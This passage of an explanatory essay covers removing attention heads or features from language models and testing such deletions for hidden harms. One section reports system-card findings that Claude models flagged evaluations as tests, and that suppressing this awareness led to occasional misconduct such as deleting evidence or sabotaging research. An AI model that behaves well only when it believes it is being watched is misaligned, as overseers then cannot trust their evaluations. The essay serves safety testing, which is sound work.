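The intervention can't change the model's answers, because it acts after the model has given them. Permanent removal would be very different, because the parts would be missing for every task. For Llama on PopQA, the ten parts are two attention heads and eight of the model's 28 feed-forward blocks, including those in the first three layers.

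A method called CoCHI does switch heads off all the time. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, used trainable gates like those of Nam and colleagues to find heads that support confident wrong answers and heads that don't support confident right ones. From these they kept a short list of the highest-scoring heads. They also tried simpler choices, with these results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

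| Heads switched off | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None, but with rescaled logits | 60.1% | 0.057 |
| All that support confident wrong answers | 20.4% | 0.475 |
| Random heads, equal in number to a chosen set | 21.1% | 0.433 |
| All that interfere with confident right answers | 42.7% | 0.069 |
| CoCHI's ten heads | 61.2% | 0.049 |

Switching off every head that supported confident mistakes took accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off random heads did just as much damage, so the drop doesn't show that the heads behind confident mistakes also produce the right answers. In the fourth row, the model has a respectable ECE of 0.069 despite losing 17 points of accuracy, so a good calibration score doesn't rule out damage.

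The paper doesn't give the number of heads in the random sets. Removing ten random heads out of Llama's 1,024 would be unlikely to do so much harm, so the random sets were probably much larger than CoCHI's. If so, the paper lacks the most useful comparison, between removing CoCHI's ten heads and removing ten random ones.

Ren and colleagues tried switching off every number of heads from 1 to 20 and chose the number with the lowest ECE, provided that accuracy fell by no more than 1%. But the reported spread in accuracy for Llama on MMLU was about six points, so a 1% limit would be hard to enforce. They also suggest removing the heads permanently to make the model smaller. All five of their tests were multiple choice, so the effects on writing, long reasoning and conversation are unknown.

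Testing features one at a time can miss an effect. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, removed 300 sparse-autoencoder features one by one, which changed the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.0125 percentage points. Steering with the 128 most promising features made accuracy and ECE slightly worse. But a small network that read the whole residual stream and adjusted the probabilities of the answer options cut Mistral 7B's ECE on MMLU from 18.5% to 3.3%. The relevant information was in the stream, spread over many features. So a developer who deletes ten parts separately and sees no harm still has to test deleting all ten together.

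### Acting only when an answer looks wrong

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, weakened heads only when the model seemed to be confidently wrong. Their models solved mathematics problems and then wrote "yes" or "no" to say whether they were confident. A simple classifier, or probe, read the residual stream in a middle layer and estimated the probability $p$ that a confident answer was wrong. The next four layers then replaced the output $z_h$ of each head with

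$$z_h'=\bigl(1+(g_h-1)\,s\bigr)\,z_h,\qquad s=\begin{cases}p & \text{if } p\ge 0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where training sets the number $g_h$ for each head. If $g_h$ is 0.25 and the probe gives a probability of 0.8, the head's output shrinks to 40% of its normal size. If the probe gives 0.3, nothing changes.

The possible harm was part of the training objective. Let $\Delta$ be the intact model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured in logits, and $\Delta'$ the preference after the intervention. Training minimised

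$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{wrong}}\bigl[\max(0,\Delta'-m)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{right}}\bigl[\max(0,\,0.7\Delta-\Delta')\bigr]+\lambda\sum_h|g_h-1|$$

The first term pushes the preference for "yes" below a target $m$ when the answer is wrong. The second penalises the intervention when a right answer keeps less than 70% of its original preference, and the third discourages unnecessary changes to heads.

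The researchers reported the benefit and the damage side by side. One version acted at the last token before "yes" or "no", and another at the five tokens before that. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which had an ECE of 21.9% when intact:

| Where it acts | Wrong answers, "yes" → "no" | Right answers, "yes" → "no" | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 11.7% |
| Five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 9.2% |

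Suppose that 780 of 1,000 confident answers are right and 220 are wrong. Intervening at the last token withdraws the "yes" from about 181 wrong answers and 84 right ones, while intervening earlier withdraws it from about 139 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Intervening at the last token therefore catches 42 more mistakes but casts doubt on 44 more correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is, so it can't be decided from ECE alone.

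The method was weaker on Gemma 3 4B, where acting at the last token corrected 52.5% of the confident mistakes and damaged 11.6% of the confident right answers. Li and colleagues tested only mathematics problems with a yes-or-no confidence field.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

Laboratories have also suppressed internal features in their own commercial models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a 2025 safety report, describes how Anthropic tried to find out whether the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. In 100 invented scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it mentioned that the situation looked like a test.

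The researchers suppressed 14 directions in the model's internal state, one at a time. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a real scenario and one describing a fictional one. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misconduct.

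A feature that seems only to spoil tests may also help keep the model from misbehaving. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. The suppressed directions might also represent something about ethics, or suppressing them might have damaged the model's reasoning. The comparison with random features makes general damage less likely, though changes of the same size may not be equally disruptive.

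In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the suppression raised the misconduct rate from zero to a few percent. In scenarios about financial crime the rate stayed at zero, so anyone who had tested only those would have concluded that the suppression was harmless. The researchers also set the suppression's strength by trial and error and left out garbled replies. That makes sense for studying misconduct, but a developer who planned to use the altered model would need to count the garbled replies as failures.

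*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports a similar result in a later Claude model, where suppressing directions linked to awareness of being tested made the model more likely to cooperate with misuse. Other side effects are harder to foresee. *Section 4b*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that strengthening positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions by about 4%, while strengthening negative ones reduced them by 5–6%.

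### Why an average misses a rare harm

Suppose a deletion lowers accuracy by 20 points on 1% of prompts and makes no difference on average to the rest. Overall accuracy falls by

$$0.01\times 20=0.2\text{ points},$$

or two questions in 1,000. Chance alone can easily move a score by more than that.

The paired test for flips gives the number of questions needed to notice the loss. If a share $f$ of answers flip and accuracy changes by $d$, the test detects the change four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, when the number of questions is about

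$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 f}{d^2}=\frac{7.84\,f}{d^2}$$

For a test of only affected prompts, $d$ is 0.20. If 25% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, $f$ is 0.30 and the tester needs 59 questions. For a test of ordinary prompts, $d$ is 0.002. If 5% of the answers to unaffected prompts flip at random, $f$ is 0.0525 and the tester needs about 103,000 questions. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller losses.

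| Loss on the affected 1% | Flips among affected prompts | Targeted questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30% | 59 | 103,000 |
| 10 points | 20% | 157 | 404,000 |
| 5 points | 15% | 470 | 1,600,000 |

Most of the difference comes from the random flips on unaffected prompts. Without them, 5,880 ordinary questions would be enough to detect the 20-point loss, because about 59 would be affected.

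A different formula applies to behaviour that the intact model never shows, such as deleting evidence. If the altered model shows it in a share $r$ of scenarios, a tester needs about $3/r$ scenarios to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A rate of 8% requires 36 scenarios, and a rate of 1% requires about 300. With only 50 scenarios, a tester would miss behaviour that has a 1% rate about 60% of the time.

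Anthropic already routinely tests its models for particular harms. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 automated investigations per model, starting from about 2,100 written instructions. Most investigations contained many conversations.

### Before the deletion

The first step is to check whether a change that removes nothing gives the same benefit. Rescaling the logits, clarifying the prompt or adding a few worked examples has matched or beaten several of the interventions described so far.

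If deletion still looks worthwhile, the developer should write down before testing which functions the parts might serve and how large a loss would be unacceptable. After seeing a bad result, it is too easy to dismiss it as unimportant. Testers also need the list to choose their questions, because a few dozen questions can detect a rare harm only if they target it.

To find ideas for the list, the tester can run the intact and altered models on varied text and read the passages where the log loss rises most. MNEME automates a similar comparison using internal features. If the passages suggest that a head helps with copying names from a contract, the tester writes new questions about contracts. The original passages can't be the test, because the tester picked them for their large increases in loss.

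Even without such clues, earlier research suggests what to put on the list for SmolLM3's three heads:

- Following an unusual rule shown by examples in the prompt.
- Answering from a passage that contradicts what the model learned in training.
- Avoiding an unwanted repetition when a text repeats a clause and then changes it.
- Recognising a question that has no answer.

Next, before running the tests, the developer decides which parts to delete, what will replace their output, and how strongly to apply the deletion. Changing any of these choices after seeing the results brings back the selection bias that makes lucky deletions look good, and it can hide harms in the same way.

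The developer should also compare the planned deletion with random deletions of the same number of parts from the same layers, with outputs of similar size. The sizes need to match because some heads do almost nothing, and deleting those would do so little harm that the planned deletion would look bad by comparison. With 19 random sets, the planned deletion would do the worst of all 20 by chance only one time in 20. Even if it does no worse than the random sets, the loss still affects users, so the deletion should not go ahead just because others would be equally harmful.

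### What to measure

Log loss on broad text is the best general check, because it uses every token and doesn't require guessing the right task. The tester should break it down by type of text and look at the largest losses as well as the average. When Baroni and colleagues removed the rescaling steps from GPT-2 XL, three passages accounted for nearly all the damage.

Calibration should be checked with a second measure as well as ECE, such as the Brier score, because ECE can fall when a model's confidence scores no longer separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Rescaling the altered model's logits is also worth trying. If that removes most of the calibration error, the damage to calibration is easy to repair.

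To check whether the removal changed how often the model declines to answer, the tester should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and include questions that have no answer. Anthropic reports its factual tests this way and also gives the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. On one such test, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It would have looked better on accuracy alone, but its net score was slightly lower, with the difference within the margin of error.

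The tester should then check other tasks, starting with any that already have questions, as some did in the SmolLM3 study. On every task, the tester should count the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and read the new mistakes. Twenty new mistakes about negative numbers suggest that the model lost a function, whereas twenty spread over many topics may be noise.

### Strength, reversibility and conditions

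Deleting a head means multiplying its output by zero. Trying 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 first shows how the gain and the losses grow. If half strength gives most of the gain with little of the loss, there is no reason to remove the head completely. In four of the six combinations of model and dataset that Zhao and colleagues tested, calibration was best at a steering strength of about 0.5 to 0.6 and got worse beyond it. An earlier Anthropic study of steering found a similar limit. The model's abilities held up between −5 and 5 on the study's scale and declined significantly outside that range. The tester should choose the strength using the same questions used to pick the parts, so that the final test questions don't influence the choice.

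A reversible change protects against harms that every test missed. If a developer switches heads off at run time, they can restore them as soon as a user reports a problem. Permanently removing only a few heads has little added benefit. Cutting out SmolLM3's three heads, for example, would hardly make the model smaller or faster.

A conditional change limits the harm from the start. The developer could switch off SmolLM3's three heads only when a prompt asks for arithmetic. Suppose that the detector wrongly fires on 2% of other prompts, and that the deletion causes a 20-point loss on one rare kind. If the detector's mistakes are spread evenly, the average loss on that kind of prompt falls from 20 points to

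$$0.02\times 20=0.4\text{ points}.$$

The detector's mistakes may not be spread evenly. A detector for arithmetic is most likely to wrongly flag texts full of numbers, such as invoices, and those could be the texts where the heads matter. The tester therefore has to test the detector and the deletion together.

Anthropic's experience with a different conditional measure supports testing the whole system. Claude Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers that can hand a risky conversation to another model. In about 720 investigations of the whole system, Anthropic found small regressions in behaviour that tests of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed. They occurred because the replacement model was sometimes less well aligned.

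Users should also be able to see when a conditional change is active, or they can't report its mistakes. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's plan to steer its model in a narrow set of cases without telling the user, to avoid helping develop frontier models. After strong criticism, the company changed the plan within 48 hours, and users now see when another model takes over.

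Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but none of the studies above applied all of them to a deletion that raised a benchmark score.

| Step | Tested practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Try a milder change first | Comparisons with rescaled logits and with prompts | |
| List possible functions and acceptable losses | Partly: the H-Neurons study checked trivia answers while choosing neurons | Writing the full list in advance |
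| Fix the deletion before testing | The SmolLM3 search, on the task it was trying to improve | Doing the same for side effects |
| Compare with random deletions | Ren and colleagues; Anthropic | Using 19 sets matched by layer and output size |
| Measure log loss, calibration, refusals, other tasks and flips | Each one separately, in different studies | Using them together to approve or reject a deletion |
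| Vary the strength | Steering experiments | Applying the same rule to heads deleted for accuracy |
| Make the change conditional | Li and colleagues, on stated confidence in mathematics | Switching off harmful heads for one task only |

### Objections

Checking for hidden costs can take far fewer model answers than finding the part to remove. Suppose the list has 20 possible functions. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, each test needs a threshold of 0.25%, which raises the number of targeted questions needed to detect a 20-point loss from 59 to about 112 per function. Running all 2,240 questions on the intact model, the altered model and 19 random deletions takes about 47,000 answers. That is about 3% of the answers used in the search for SmolLM3's arithmetic heads, which took at least 741 runs of 2,000 questions, or nearly 1.5 million answers. Writing good questions also takes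 people's time, which may be the larger burden. For a small experiment that nobody will deploy, a few existing tests and log loss on varied text are probably enough.

No set of tests can show that a deletion is harmless, because tests can't cover every possible side effect. Most lists of side effects would leave out the one involving emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview, for example. But tests can put limits on how often particular harms are likely to occur. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 suitable scenarios, the true rate in such scenarios is probably below 1%. The tester can start with the harms that would be most serious or are most likely given the evidence. The main reason to keep the change reversible is that some side effects will always go untested.

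The hardest objection to answer is that checks become targets. If a developer keeps trying deletions until one passes, the final model passes by construction, and the result says much less about its safety. Suppose each harmful deletion has a 20% chance of slipping through the tests. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has slipped through is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%.$$

A second set of questions, used only once, on the final candidate, would still catch that deletion 80% of the time. If the candidate fails and the developer tries another, the second set is no longer fresh. Outsiders could better judge the result if the developer reported how many deletions were tried.

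New questions don't help if the model can detect that they are a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mentioned being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been only modest. To check for harms that depend on how the model behaves, the tester should therefore include prompts that closely resemble real use and keep monitoring the altered model after release.
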